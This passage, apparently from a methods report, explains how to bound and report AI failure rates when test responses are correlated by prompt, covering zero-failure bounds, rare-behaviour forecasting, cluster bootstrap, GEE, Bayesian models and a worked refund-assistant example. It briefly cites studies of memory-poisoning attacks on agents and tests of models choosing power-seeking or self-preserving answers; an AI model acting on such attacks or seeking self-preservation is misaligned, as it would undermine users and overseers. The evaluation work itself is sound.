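Both middle bounds use ρ = 0.1, but one is two and a half times the other. The design effect depends on the variance of the number of failures, which comes mostly from prompts that fail many times. The chance of seeing zero failures depends on how many prompts fail at least once. The beta distribution contains many prompts that fail only once in 100 responses. Such a prompt adds little to the variance, but its one failure is enough to keep a test from having zero failures.

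*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that the average failure rate p and the correlation ρ do not determine the chance of seeing no failures. The proof compares the beta distribution with another that has the same p and ρ, in which a share p/r of prompts fail at rate r = p + ρ(1 − p) and the rest never fail.

In the paper's example, p and ρ are both 0.1. Under the beta distribution, every prompt fails if the tester samples it enough times. Under the two-point distribution, only 52.6% of prompts can fail, and each does so on 19% of samples. Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula predicts that 65.1% of prompts will eventually fail, which is wrong for both distributions.

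For the opening case with ρ = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.13% under the beta distribution and 0.30% under the two-point distribution. If the true rate were 0.1%, an average of 2.3 of the 100 prompts would show a failure under the beta distribution, but only 1.0 would under the two-point distribution. The chance of seeing no failures in the test would be 10% under the beta distribution and 37% under the two-point distribution.

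Among distributions with the same p and ρ, the two-point distribution makes a clean test most likely. The proof uses the parabola that meets the curve (1 − θ)^100 at θ = 0 and touches it at θ = r. The parabola lies above the curve everywhere else between 0 and 1. Its average depends only on the mean and variance of θ, so it is the same for every distribution with this p and ρ. Only under the two-point distribution does the curve have the same average as the parabola. A tester who is confident about ρ but not about the shape of the distribution should use 0.30%.

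The effective-sample-size shortcut gave a bound of 0.33%, which was slightly too high here, but it can also give one that is too low. For 10 prompts with 1,000 failure-free responses each and ρ = 0.1, the shortcut gives a bound of 3.0%, while the two-point distribution gives 3.4%.

The shape of the distribution also determines whether more responses to the same prompts would lower the bound. With 1,000 responses per prompt instead of 100, the beta-binomial bound falls from 0.13% to 0.07%, and it would keep falling slowly with more. The two-point bound stays at 0.30% because 100 responses already expose nearly every prompt that can fail. The remaining uncertainty is about how many such prompts exist outside the test.

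### A clean sample contains no estimate of ρ

If nothing failed, the tester can't replace an assumed ρ with an estimate from the data. The estimator given earlier compares the variation within prompts to the total variation, and both are zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. The beta-binomial model can't estimate ρ either, because a failure rate of zero fits the data perfectly whatever ρ is.

Bay and Yearick advise replacing negative estimates of ρ with zero, which is reasonable for a test with plenty of failures. A program that also replaces undefined estimates with zero would report the 0.03% bound, the least cautious of all, without showing that ρ could not be estimated.

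A few failures are hardly more useful than none for estimating ρ. If one response in the opening case had failed, the estimate would be −0.0001 whatever the true value, because a single failure cannot share a prompt with another. Two failures on the same prompt would raise the estimate only to 0.01. Isolated failures are common even when ρ is 0.1. In the beta-binomial model with rare failures, 36% of prompts with any failures in 100 responses have exactly one. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.05% if all responses were independent, and from 0.13% to 0.17% in the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1.

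Clean prompts can also have different failure rates. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing 100 clean responses in a row, so it may look the same as one that never fails. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a search method that uses the wording of prompts and their relation to one another to predict which clean ones deserve more samples. Failure rates can be very low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examined 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and some produced a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples.

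### When more clean results reduce confidence

A test with no failures can even be evidence that the responses are correlated. If the true failure rate in the opening case were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.005% with independent responses and 90% with perfectly correlated ones. Someone who was sure of that rate and saw no failures would have to conclude that the responses were correlated.

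Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this problem for safety-critical software, such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems. In their model, the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. They looked for the least confidence an assessor could justify after a series of tests, given only partial knowledge beforehand. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not begin testing, because a long series of successes will eventually make the assessor less confident.

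As a simplified example, suppose a tester is 90% sure that a system is good, meaning that its runs fail independently at a rate of 0.01%. The tester sees a 10% chance that the system is bad, meaning that its failure rate is 5% and a shared condition makes the runs in a test either all pass or all fail.

| Clean runs | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 78% |
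| 50,000 | 6% |

The good system would very probably have failed at least once in 50,000 runs, whereas the bad one has a 95% chance of passing a test of any length. One isolated failure among the successes would rule out the bad system completely. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which a few failures justify more confidence than zero failures. In most of the situations they studied, though, each additional failure greatly increased the amount of testing required.

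Few testers would hold exactly those two hypotheses, but this extreme example shows that more runs under the same conditions cannot settle whether those conditions were lucky. To find out, the tester has to repeat the test with new prompts, a new scaffold or a new environment.

### Borrowing ρ from somewhere else

A sample with no failures can't provide an estimate of ρ, so the tester has to take one from other data. One option is to use a related but more common failure. For example, if no response contained complete instructions for a weapon, some may have contained a partial answer, and the tester can calculate how strongly the partial answers cluster by prompt. Another option is to estimate ρ from a different model that does fail on the same prompts. This is risky because ρ can vary widely between models. In the biomedical test by Zhu and colleagues, it ranged from about 0.03 to 0.36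 across five models given the same prompts.

A third option is to use a graded score, such as a harmfulness rating from 0 to 100, which varies even when every response passes. But the correlation between scores can be a poor substitute for the correlation between failures. Noonan calculated both for 11,873 reading questions grouped by paragraph. The correlation between the scores was −0.003, which suggests no clustering, but it was 0.064 when Noonan recorded only whether each score was in the top 10%.

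Noonan's main result explains why these substitutes can fail. Suppose an analyst uses a sample to set a cutoff that a share q of a population should fall below. A different sample would give a different cutoff, so the true share below it varies. Noonan proves that for n observations in clusters of size m, the variance of this share in large samples is approximately

q(1 − q)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ(q)].

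Here ρ(q) measures whether two members of a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. The bracketed term is the usual design effect, but it changes with q, so a dataset's effective sample size does too.

Noonan demonstrated this with 14,041 sentences from 946 documents. Each sentence had a score for how poorly a name-recognition model had handled it. Noonan repeatedly drew samples of whole documents totaling about 1,000 sentences, set a cutoff, and measured how much the share of sentences scoring below it varied.

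| Share of sentences below the cutoff | Correlation within documents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 621 |

The same 1,000 rows are therefore equivalent to 217 independent observations for a question about the median and 621 for a question about the top 5%. If a tester defines failure as a score above some cutoff, raising the cutoff can change ρ substantially, even though the responses are the same.

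The rare event's rate is measured less precisely relative to its size, even with a larger effective sample size. With 217 observations, the standard error of a 50% rate is 3.4 points, or 7% of the rate. With 621, the standard error of a 5% rate is 0.9 points, or 17% of the rate.

### Rare failures and shared triggers

In Noonan's documents the correlation fell as the event became rarer, but Noonan shows that whether this happens depends on how the extreme scores arise. A tester therefore can't assume that a ρ taken from a common failure is too high for a rare one and so gives a cautious bound.

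If one response to a prompt fails, the chance that another also fails is p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost equal to ρ when p is tiny. Whether ρ stays large as failures become rarer therefore depends on whether a second failure on the same prompt remains likely.

When each pair of scores from a cluster follows a two-dimensional bell curve, exceedances become less correlated as the threshold rises. If the scores have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between exceedances is 0.32 for the top 10% and 0.18 for the top 1%, and it approaches zero at still higher thresholds. This happens because an extreme score requires both a difficult prompt and an unlucky response, and two responses to the same prompt are seldom both that unlucky.

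Noonan also gives a case where the correlation persists as events become rarer. Half of all pairs have identical scores, and in the other half one score is high exactly when the other is low. The correlation between scores is zero, but the correlation between exceedances is 0.44 for the top 10% and 0.49 for the top 1%, and it approaches 0.5 as the threshold rises. In this case, an estimate of the correlation for a rare event based on a more common one would be too low.

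Additional training can reduce an AI model's failure rate with or without reducing the correlation between samples from the same prompt. That correlation is ρ = V/[p(1 − p)], where p is the mean failure rate and V is the variance of failure rates between prompts. If training cuts every prompt's failure rate by a factor of ten, p falls by a factor of ten, V by a factor of 100, and ρ by a factor of about ten. If training instead makes failing prompts ten times rarer but leaves their failure rates unchanged, p and V both fall by a factor of about ten, and ρ hardly changes.

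The second pattern is typical of failures with a shared trigger, such as a particular phrase or a malformed reply from a tool. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the model then fails 80% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.08% and ρ is 0.80. If only one prompt in a million contains it, ρ is still 0.80. A test with 100 prompts has a 90% chance of missing even the one-in-a-thousand trigger, and sampling more responses to those prompts would not lower that chance.

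Conventional software has similar faults. Salako and Zhao cite work from the late 1980s and early 1990s on failure regions, groups of neighbouring inputs that all make a program fail. A system that operates in a changing environment can enter such a region and stay there, so its failures come in runs. Before using a ρ from a more common failure, the tester should ask whether the rare failure could have its own trigger. Dangerous failures may often have one, because developers have usually removed those that appear under ordinary conditions.

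### Assuming a range of values

When no substitute is convincing, the tester can calculate the bound for several values of ρ and let readers choose. The next table does this for the opening case. The last column uses the two-point distribution, which gives the highest possible bound for each ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
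| 0.1 | 0.13% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.58% | 1.50% |
| 0.9 | 1.91% | 2.66% |
| 1 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The value of ρ matters only if the decision would change somewhere between a failure rate of 0.03% and one of 2.95%. In that case, the table shows how much correlation would be enough to change it. For example, someone who requires a failure rate below 1% could accept this test if they are confident that ρ is no higher than about 0.3.

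Banks have the same difficulty with groups of very safe loans with no defaults. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* assumes a correlation between borrowers and calculates upper bounds on the default rate. The correlation raises the bound most at high confidence levels, making it six times larger at 99.9%.

The effect can be large in studies of AI agents. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, counted how often successful attacks on an agent's stored memory left a particular trace in its activity log. In one part of the study, none of 141 successful attacks left the trace. Treating the attacks as independent trials gives an upper bound of 2.65% on how often the trace appears.

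However, the 141 trials came from only nine configurations. Leong had planned 36, but an audit found that one factor had no effect on the generated cases, so only 12 were distinct, and nine of these contributed trials to the count. Treating each configuration as one unit gives an upper bound of 29.9%. Leong reports both bounds and states that the design does not support the assumption of independent trials that the lower bound requires. The study had also set a minimum of ten configurations in advance, so Leong treats the result as suggestive, not confirmed.

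For assumed values of ρ from 0.1 to 1, Leong's bounds run from 8.8% to 41.7%. The highest exceeds the 29.9% bound for nine independent configurations, probably because the configurations supplied unequal numbers of trials. With equal numbers, perfectly correlated trials would be equivalent to nine independent ones, but unequal numbers can reduce the effective sample size to about 5.4, which would produce the 41.7%. That effective sample size again describes the variance of the pooled rate, not the chance of seeing no failures. If all trials in a configuration have the same outcome, and the number of trials is unrelated to that outcome, the chance of seeing no failures depends only on the number of configurations, so 29.9% is the better figure.

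### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a test with no failures. A passing response does not show how close the model came to failing, so instead of recording one outcome per prompt, they estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the still higher ones that a larger set of prompts would contain.

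They estimate the probabilities in two ways. One is to sample many responses to each prompt and count the failures, which takes a lot of computation. The other is to choose one specific harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model would write it, using the probabilities the model assigns to each token. This takes only a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

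The extrapolation uses a transformed score for each prompt, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is now that prompt's own elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that for a broad class of distributions, the score that one item in n exceeds increases linearly with ln n once n is large enough. Jones and colleagues assume that ψ belongs to this class, fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend it to larger n.

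Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. If the pattern continues, the elicitation probability is 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 2.1% for the worst in 100,000 and 5.4% for the worst in a million.

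The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in the sample, not just the highest ten.

| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
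|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method did better with more data, with 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

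The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request and searched them for a keyword specific to the substance. They included only substances for which no request in a sample of 100 had an elicitation probability above 50%. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether a request in the larger set would exceed 50%.

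They also tested whether a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) would make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

These results are encouraging because the method can warn of a failure that no test response showed. But it replaces direct observation with several assumptions, including that the line through ten points continues beyond them. Jones and colleagues could check only sets up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a deployed model may receive billions of requests. They give theoretical reasons to expect a straight line but no guarantee that a given test reaches the range where it holds. They also give no intervals for their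 forecasts, even though ten scores from another sample could produce a noticeably different slope.

The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones are independent draws from one distribution. This held in the experiments, where the same model wrote both sets with the same instructions, but real attackers adapt to the replies they get. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of rare behaviours under several stated distributions of prompts, and the results differed considerably. The ten highest scores may also all come from variants of one template. The line then reflects how much those variants differ, which is a poor guide to what a new template would do.

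Another possibility is to train models whose rare failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried this on natural prompts, and the forecast error fell in all 12 training runs. But the training also ruined the models' replies, so the paper does not count these runs as evidence that the approach works on natural prompts.

Forecasting is hardest when failures share a trigger. The method works when the test includes milder versions of the prompts that will later cause failures, so that scores rise gradually towards them. If a failure depends on a phrase that no test prompt contains, the test prompts' elicitation probabilities may be no higher than in a model without the fault, and the forecast would then be the same for both models.

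## Calculating and reporting an interval for correlated samples

Suppose a company randomly samples 20 requests from its customer-service log and has a chat assistant answer each one ten times. A response fails if it promises a refund the company does not offer. Seventeen requests produce no failures, two produce one failure each, and one produces four.

Six of the 200 responses (3%) failed. If the responses were independent, the exact two-sided 95% interval would be 1.1% to 6.4%. That interval is too narrow because four of the six failures came from one prompt. The estimator given earlier gives an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.20, so the design effect is 2.8 and the 200 responses carry about as much information as 72 independent ones.

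Several methods allow for the clustering, and they give quite different answers.

| Method | Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, ignoring clusters | Failure rate per response | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| One outcome per prompt, Wilson | Share of prompts that fail at least once in ten responses | 15% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| One outcome per prompt, exact | Share of prompts that fail at least once in ten responses | 15% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
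| Cluster bootstrap | Failure rate per response | 3% | 0% to 7.5% |
| Generalised estimating equations | Failure rate per response | 3% | 0.8% to 10.7% |
| Beta-binomial model, Bayesian | Failure rate per response | 6.6% | 1.6% to 16% |

### One outcome per prompt

The simplest method is to reduce each prompt to a single result. A prompt counts as failed if any of its ten responses failed, which gives 3 failures in 20 trials. The prompts are independent draws from the log, so the tester can use a standard binomial interval.

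The exact interval is the Clopper–Pearson method from the opening section. The Wilson interval contains every rate q that satisfies

|q̂ − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n),

where q̂ is the observed rate. Because the standard error depends on the candidate rate q, not on q̂ as in the Wald interval, the Wilson interval always has some width. With no failures in 20 prompts, it would run from 0% to 16%.

Both intervals describe the share of prompts that fail at least once in ten responses, and this share would rise if the tester sampled 50 responses per prompt. The share suits questions about users who can retry. The failure rate per response can be no higher than this share and no lower than a tenth of it, so the exact interval puts the rate per response between 0.3% and 38%. That range is very wide, but it requires no assumption about ρ.

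A tester who wants to estimate the rate per response directly can decide in advance to score only the first response to each prompt. The exact interval is then valid for that rate, but the tester discards 180 responses. In this dataset, a sample of one random response per prompt would contain no failures 49% of the time.

The method works only if the prompts are independent. If the 20 requests came from five customers, each customer would be one trial. The method also requires the same number of responses to every prompt.

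### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the data. The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters:

1. Draw 20 prompts from the original 20 with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten responses to each drawn prompt and calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
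4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates.

This method estimates the rate per response in the population of prompts. It keeps each prompt's responses together, so it needs no value for ρ and no assumption about how those responses are related. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a software library that includes this method and warns that the library's Wilson and exact intervals assume independent scores.

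Accounting for correlation can widen an interval substantially. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues reported failures of AI agents, and 81 of the 336 records in its main analysis (24%) involved actual harm. The Wilson interval is 20% to 29%. Resampling the websites that first published the reports, instead of the individual records, widens it to 15% to 38%. The ratio of the widths implies a design effect of about 6, so the 336 records hold about as much information as 50 or 60 independent ones.

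No resampling method corrects for how the records entered the catalogue. In the full set of 487 records, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field events and safety failures, but in 5 of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share of records with harm mainly reflects the mix of these two groups, so *The Agent Incident Registry* does not treat it as the risk of deploying an agent.

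The cluster bootstrap fails in cases like the refund test. The chance that a resample contains none of the three failing prompts is (17/20)^20, or 3.9%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit is zero, even though the assistant did fail.

If the test had found no failures, every resample would have a failure rate of zero, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. More resamples would not help, because the method can only draw from outcomes already in the data. A tester who finds no failures needs the exact bound on prompts or the beta-binomial bound from the section on zero failures.

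Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulations to warn against bootstrap intervals for any evaluation with fewer than 100 items. A software check may not reveal the problem. Chandrahas tested the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets, which gives a coverage estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a method that covered the true value 92% of the time could easily pass this test.

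### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) extend ordinary regression to clustered data. The analyst models the average failure rate, usually through its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and chooses a "working" correlation for responses to the same prompt. This correlation affects how much weight each response gets. GEE calculates the standard error from the observed variation in the prompts' totals, so it remains valid in large samples even if the working correlation is wrong.

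With equal clusters and no other variables, the estimated rate is the pooled 3%, whose log-odds are −3.48. Miller's clustered standard error is 2.0 percentage points, and dividing 0.0201 by p(1 − p) converts it to 0.69 on the log-odds scale. The interval is −3.48 ± 1.96 × 0.69, or −4.83 to −2.12, which converts back to 0.8% to 10.7%. Without the change of scale, the interval would have been −0.9% to 6.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

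GEE estimates the average rate over the population of prompts. Its main advantage over the bootstrap is that it can include explanatory variables, such as the scaffold or the language of the prompt, and give a clustered standard error for each effect.

The method cannot handle a test with no failures, because the log-odds of a zero failure rate are minus infinity. If clusters differ in size, the working correlation also determines how the method weights them and therefore which quantity it estimates, as with the weightings compared earlier.

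### Few clusters and few failing clusters

Clustered standard errors, and therefore GEE intervals, become accurate only as the number of clusters grows. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015), by Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, is a widely used guide to them, written for economists. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of its advice, the estimated variance tends to be too small when there are few clusters, and about 50 is a standard minimum. They add that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

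The refund test has only 20 clusters. A common correction divides by 19 instead of 20 when calculating the variance and replaces 1.96 with 2.09, the corresponding value from the t distribution. This widens the GEE interval to 0.7% to 12.0%.

Slides by Cameron and Miller (2022), *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that intervals can also be too narrow when there are many clusters. This can happen when failures are rare. In the refund test, removing the prompt with four failures would lower the estimated rate from 3% to 1.1% and the standard error from 2.0 points to 0.7. A sample that missed that prompt would therefore have given both a lower rate and a much narrower interval. A test of 1,000 prompts in which only three fail has the same weakness, so the tester should look at the number of failing prompts as well as the total.

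### Beta-binomial and hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis of the beta-binomial model starts with priors for the average rate p and the correlation ρ, and updates them with the number of failures on each prompt. The result is a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of its probability. Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval gives the probability that the rate lies in a given range, provided the reader accepts the model and the priors.

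Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, publish a short program for this. It uses a flat prior for p and describes the clustering with a parameter d, for which ρ = 1/(d + 1). The prior for d is an exponential distribution with mean 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of p and d from the priors.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed counts, here 17 zeros, two ones and a four.
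3. Resample the pairs in proportion to these probabilities.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of p.

For the refund test, this model gives an interval of about 1.6% to 16%. The posterior mean is 6.6%, more than double the observed rate.

The priors explain much of the difference. A flat prior for p makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below it, which hardly anyone would believe of a working product. The prior for d assumes strong clustering. Its median corresponds to a ρ of 0.59, and it gives only a 1.8% chance that ρ is below 0.2, the value estimated from the data. With three failing prompts, the data are too weak to outweigh the prior, and the posterior puts ρ between about 0.2 and 0.8. If the analyst fixes ρ at 0.2 and keeps the flat prior for p, the interval is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the assumption about ρ changes the upper limit by a factor of two.

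When the sample has no failures, the Bayesian model still gives an interval, but it depends even more on the priors. An analyst should state the priors and show how the interval changes under other priors. The model is also unreliable when failure rates don't follow a beta distribution, for instance when a rare phrase makes the assistant fail nearly every time but it never fails otherwise.

In a hierarchical model, the rates of individual prompts come from a shared distribution, so the beta-binomial is a simple case. Larger hierarchical models can include separate levels for templates, scaffolds, graders and AI models. UK AISI's HiBayES (2025) is a framework for analysing AI evaluations with hierarchical models.

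*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests a rule for ending an evaluation early, and uses HiBayES to check whether the shortened runs lead to the same conclusions as full runs of 2,000 trials. For each item, the main analysis averages the repeated scores in each run and subtracts the shortened run's average from the full run's. It then models these differences across items, so repeats of an item don't count as separate items. A second model pools the results across evaluations. The intervals cover 94% of the posterior probability, so they are slightly narrower than 95% intervals from the same posterior.

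Many hierarchical models assume that the log-odds of failure follow a normal distribution across prompts. The analyst must then distinguish the failure rate of a typical prompt from the average rate. Suppose the log-odds have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. The median prompt fails 0.67% of the time, but the average failure rate is 3.2%, because a minority of prompts fail much more often. Software often reports the mean log-odds as the main result, and converting it directly into a percentage here would understate the average failure rate by a factor of nearly five.

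### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues also compared these methods in a large set of simulations. They accept the normal-approximation interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of their title), and for a single pass-or-fail rate it is the Wald interval.

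They drew 100 true success rates from a stated distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets per experiment. They then calculated each method's coverage, which is how often its interval contained the true rate and should be 95% for a 95% interval.

Normal-approximation intervals had 92.5% coverage with 100 independent questions and did worse with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior had close to 95% coverage at every sample size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for independent questions.

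The figure of 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but most safety tests concern rates near zero. The binomial formula gives the coverage for a single rate. With 100 independent trials and a true failure rate of 1%, the normal-approximation interval has only 63% coverage, mainly because 37% of such tests have no failures and give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval has 92% coverage and the exact interval 98%. When the Wilson interval misses here, it always lies above the true rate, which would make the model look worse than it is. A tester who must guarantee at least 95% coverage should still use the exact interval.

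To simulate answers to clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew the overall success rate and d from the priors in their program, then drew each cluster's success rate from the resulting beta distribution. Intervals based on either ordinary or clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small datasets. Of the methods compared, only the Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at every dataset size.

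The simulation favoured the Bayesian model. If the true values come from the analyst's priors and the model generates the data, a 95% credible interval has, by the definition of a posterior, exactly 95% coverage on average at any sample size. The main clustered experiment could therefore hardly have shown poor coverage for the Bayesian model, apart from errors in the computation. It is much better evidence that clustered standard errors fail in small samples, since they had no such advantage. However, the strong clustering in the simulated data probably made them look worse than they would on many real benchmarks.

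Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative experiments, in which the priors no longer matched the truth. They drew the overall success rate from three other distributions, and then fixed it at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian clustered model stayed close to the right coverage. But in all of these experiments, the clusters' success rates still followed a beta distribution, and where the paper states how d was drawn, it came from the same prior as before. The experiments therefore don't show how the model performs when ρ is usually small, or when a few prompts always fail and the rest never do. Even the highest fixed success rate, 95%, means a failure rate of 5%, which is high for many safety tests.

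The Bayesian model seems to be a good default for small clustered tests with moderate failure rates. It has not been shown to have good coverage when failures are rare, and the refund test shows how strongly its priors can affect the answer.

None of these methods corrects for a grader's mistakes. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate the grader's bias and then adjusts both the estimate and its interval. The correction is still needed when the grader and humans agree closely. For several measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo found that the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

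### What a report should contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a red-team test that found no failures, and most of the fields also suit tests that found some. Eight of them concern sample size and clustering:

- the trial unit, such as a prompt or a campaign
- the exact number of trials
- the exact number of failures, counted in the same unit
- the number of responses per prompt
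- ρ, either estimated from the test or given as an upper bound
- the effective sample size
- the exact 95% bound, calculated from the nominal counts
- a bound from a beta-binomial model or GEE that allows for clustering

Kaur rules out calculating the exact bound from the effective sample size. In the refund test, that would mean entering 2.2 failures in 71.9 trials into a formula for whole numbers. The exact bound on the nominal counts uses the formula correctly but assumes the trials are independent, which they may not be. If clustering is substantial, that bound alone will mislead readers, so the tester should report the adjusted bound first.

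It would also help to report the number of failures on each prompt. For the refund test, "17 prompts with none, two with one and one with four" is enough to reproduce every interval in this section. For larger tests, the developer could publish a table with one row per response, listing the item, model, score and repeat number, which is the format that Chandrahas's library reads. The table can identify each prompt by number, so developers don't have to reveal dangerous prompts.

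Kaur looked for such information in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result had an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none of the documents described how the samples depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, and gives only these totals, so other researchers should check the finding before relying on it.

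The only complete result is probably the one Kaur discusses from the Claude 2 model card, which supplied the figures for the 328-prompt test in the section on units. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, but it does report that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. This describes clustering in words, and a count of harmful responses for each prompt would have allowed readers to estimate ρ.

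The newest document in Kaur's review is the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the review does not describe reporting in late 2026. Two recent results from earlier sections show what the fields would add. Anthropic's review of Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a clear unit, the simulated session, and a denominator of about 4,100. A reader also needs to know how many different scenarios those sessions came from to judge how much independent evidence they provide. AISI's incident report uses the same unit for numerator and denominator, with 10 affected runs out of 122. Before choosing the clusters, a reader would need to know which runs shared the misconfigured prompt and which reused material left online.

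### A worked report

The company in the refund example should choose its method before it sees the results, because it could otherwise pick the method whose upper limit in the first table it preferred. Suppose it chose the Bayesian beta-binomial model in advance, with GEE as a check. Its report could contain these entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | A response that promises a refund outside the company's policy; two employees scored every response |
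| Target population | First messages from customers in the month's log |
| Trial unit | Response; the independent unit is the prompt |
| Failures and trials | 6 of 200 responses, on 3 of 20 prompts |
| Responses per prompt | 10, with different sampling seeds |
| Failures by prompt | 17 prompts with 0, two with 1, one with 4 |
| ρ | 0.20, estimated from only three failing prompts |
| Effective sample size | 72 |
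| Interval allowing for clustering | 1.6% to 16% (beta-binomial, flat prior for the rate, exponential prior with mean 1 for d) |
| Same model with ρ fixed at 0.2 | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| GEE interval, with few-cluster correction | 0.7% to 12.0% |
| Exact interval if responses were independent | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| Fixed conditions | One model version, one system prompt, one temperature |

The summary for managers could be much shorter:

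> The assistant promised an unauthorised refund in 6 of 200 test responses (3%). The failures came from three of the 20 customer requests we tested, and one request accounted for four of them. Because we tested so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 16%. The test covered first messages only, so it does not measure how often longer conversations go wrong.

If 16% is too high for the managers to approve a release, testing more prompts might settle the matter, but changing the statistical method won't. If the company had given the assistant 200 different requests once each and again found six failures, the interval of 1.1% to 6.4% would have been valid.
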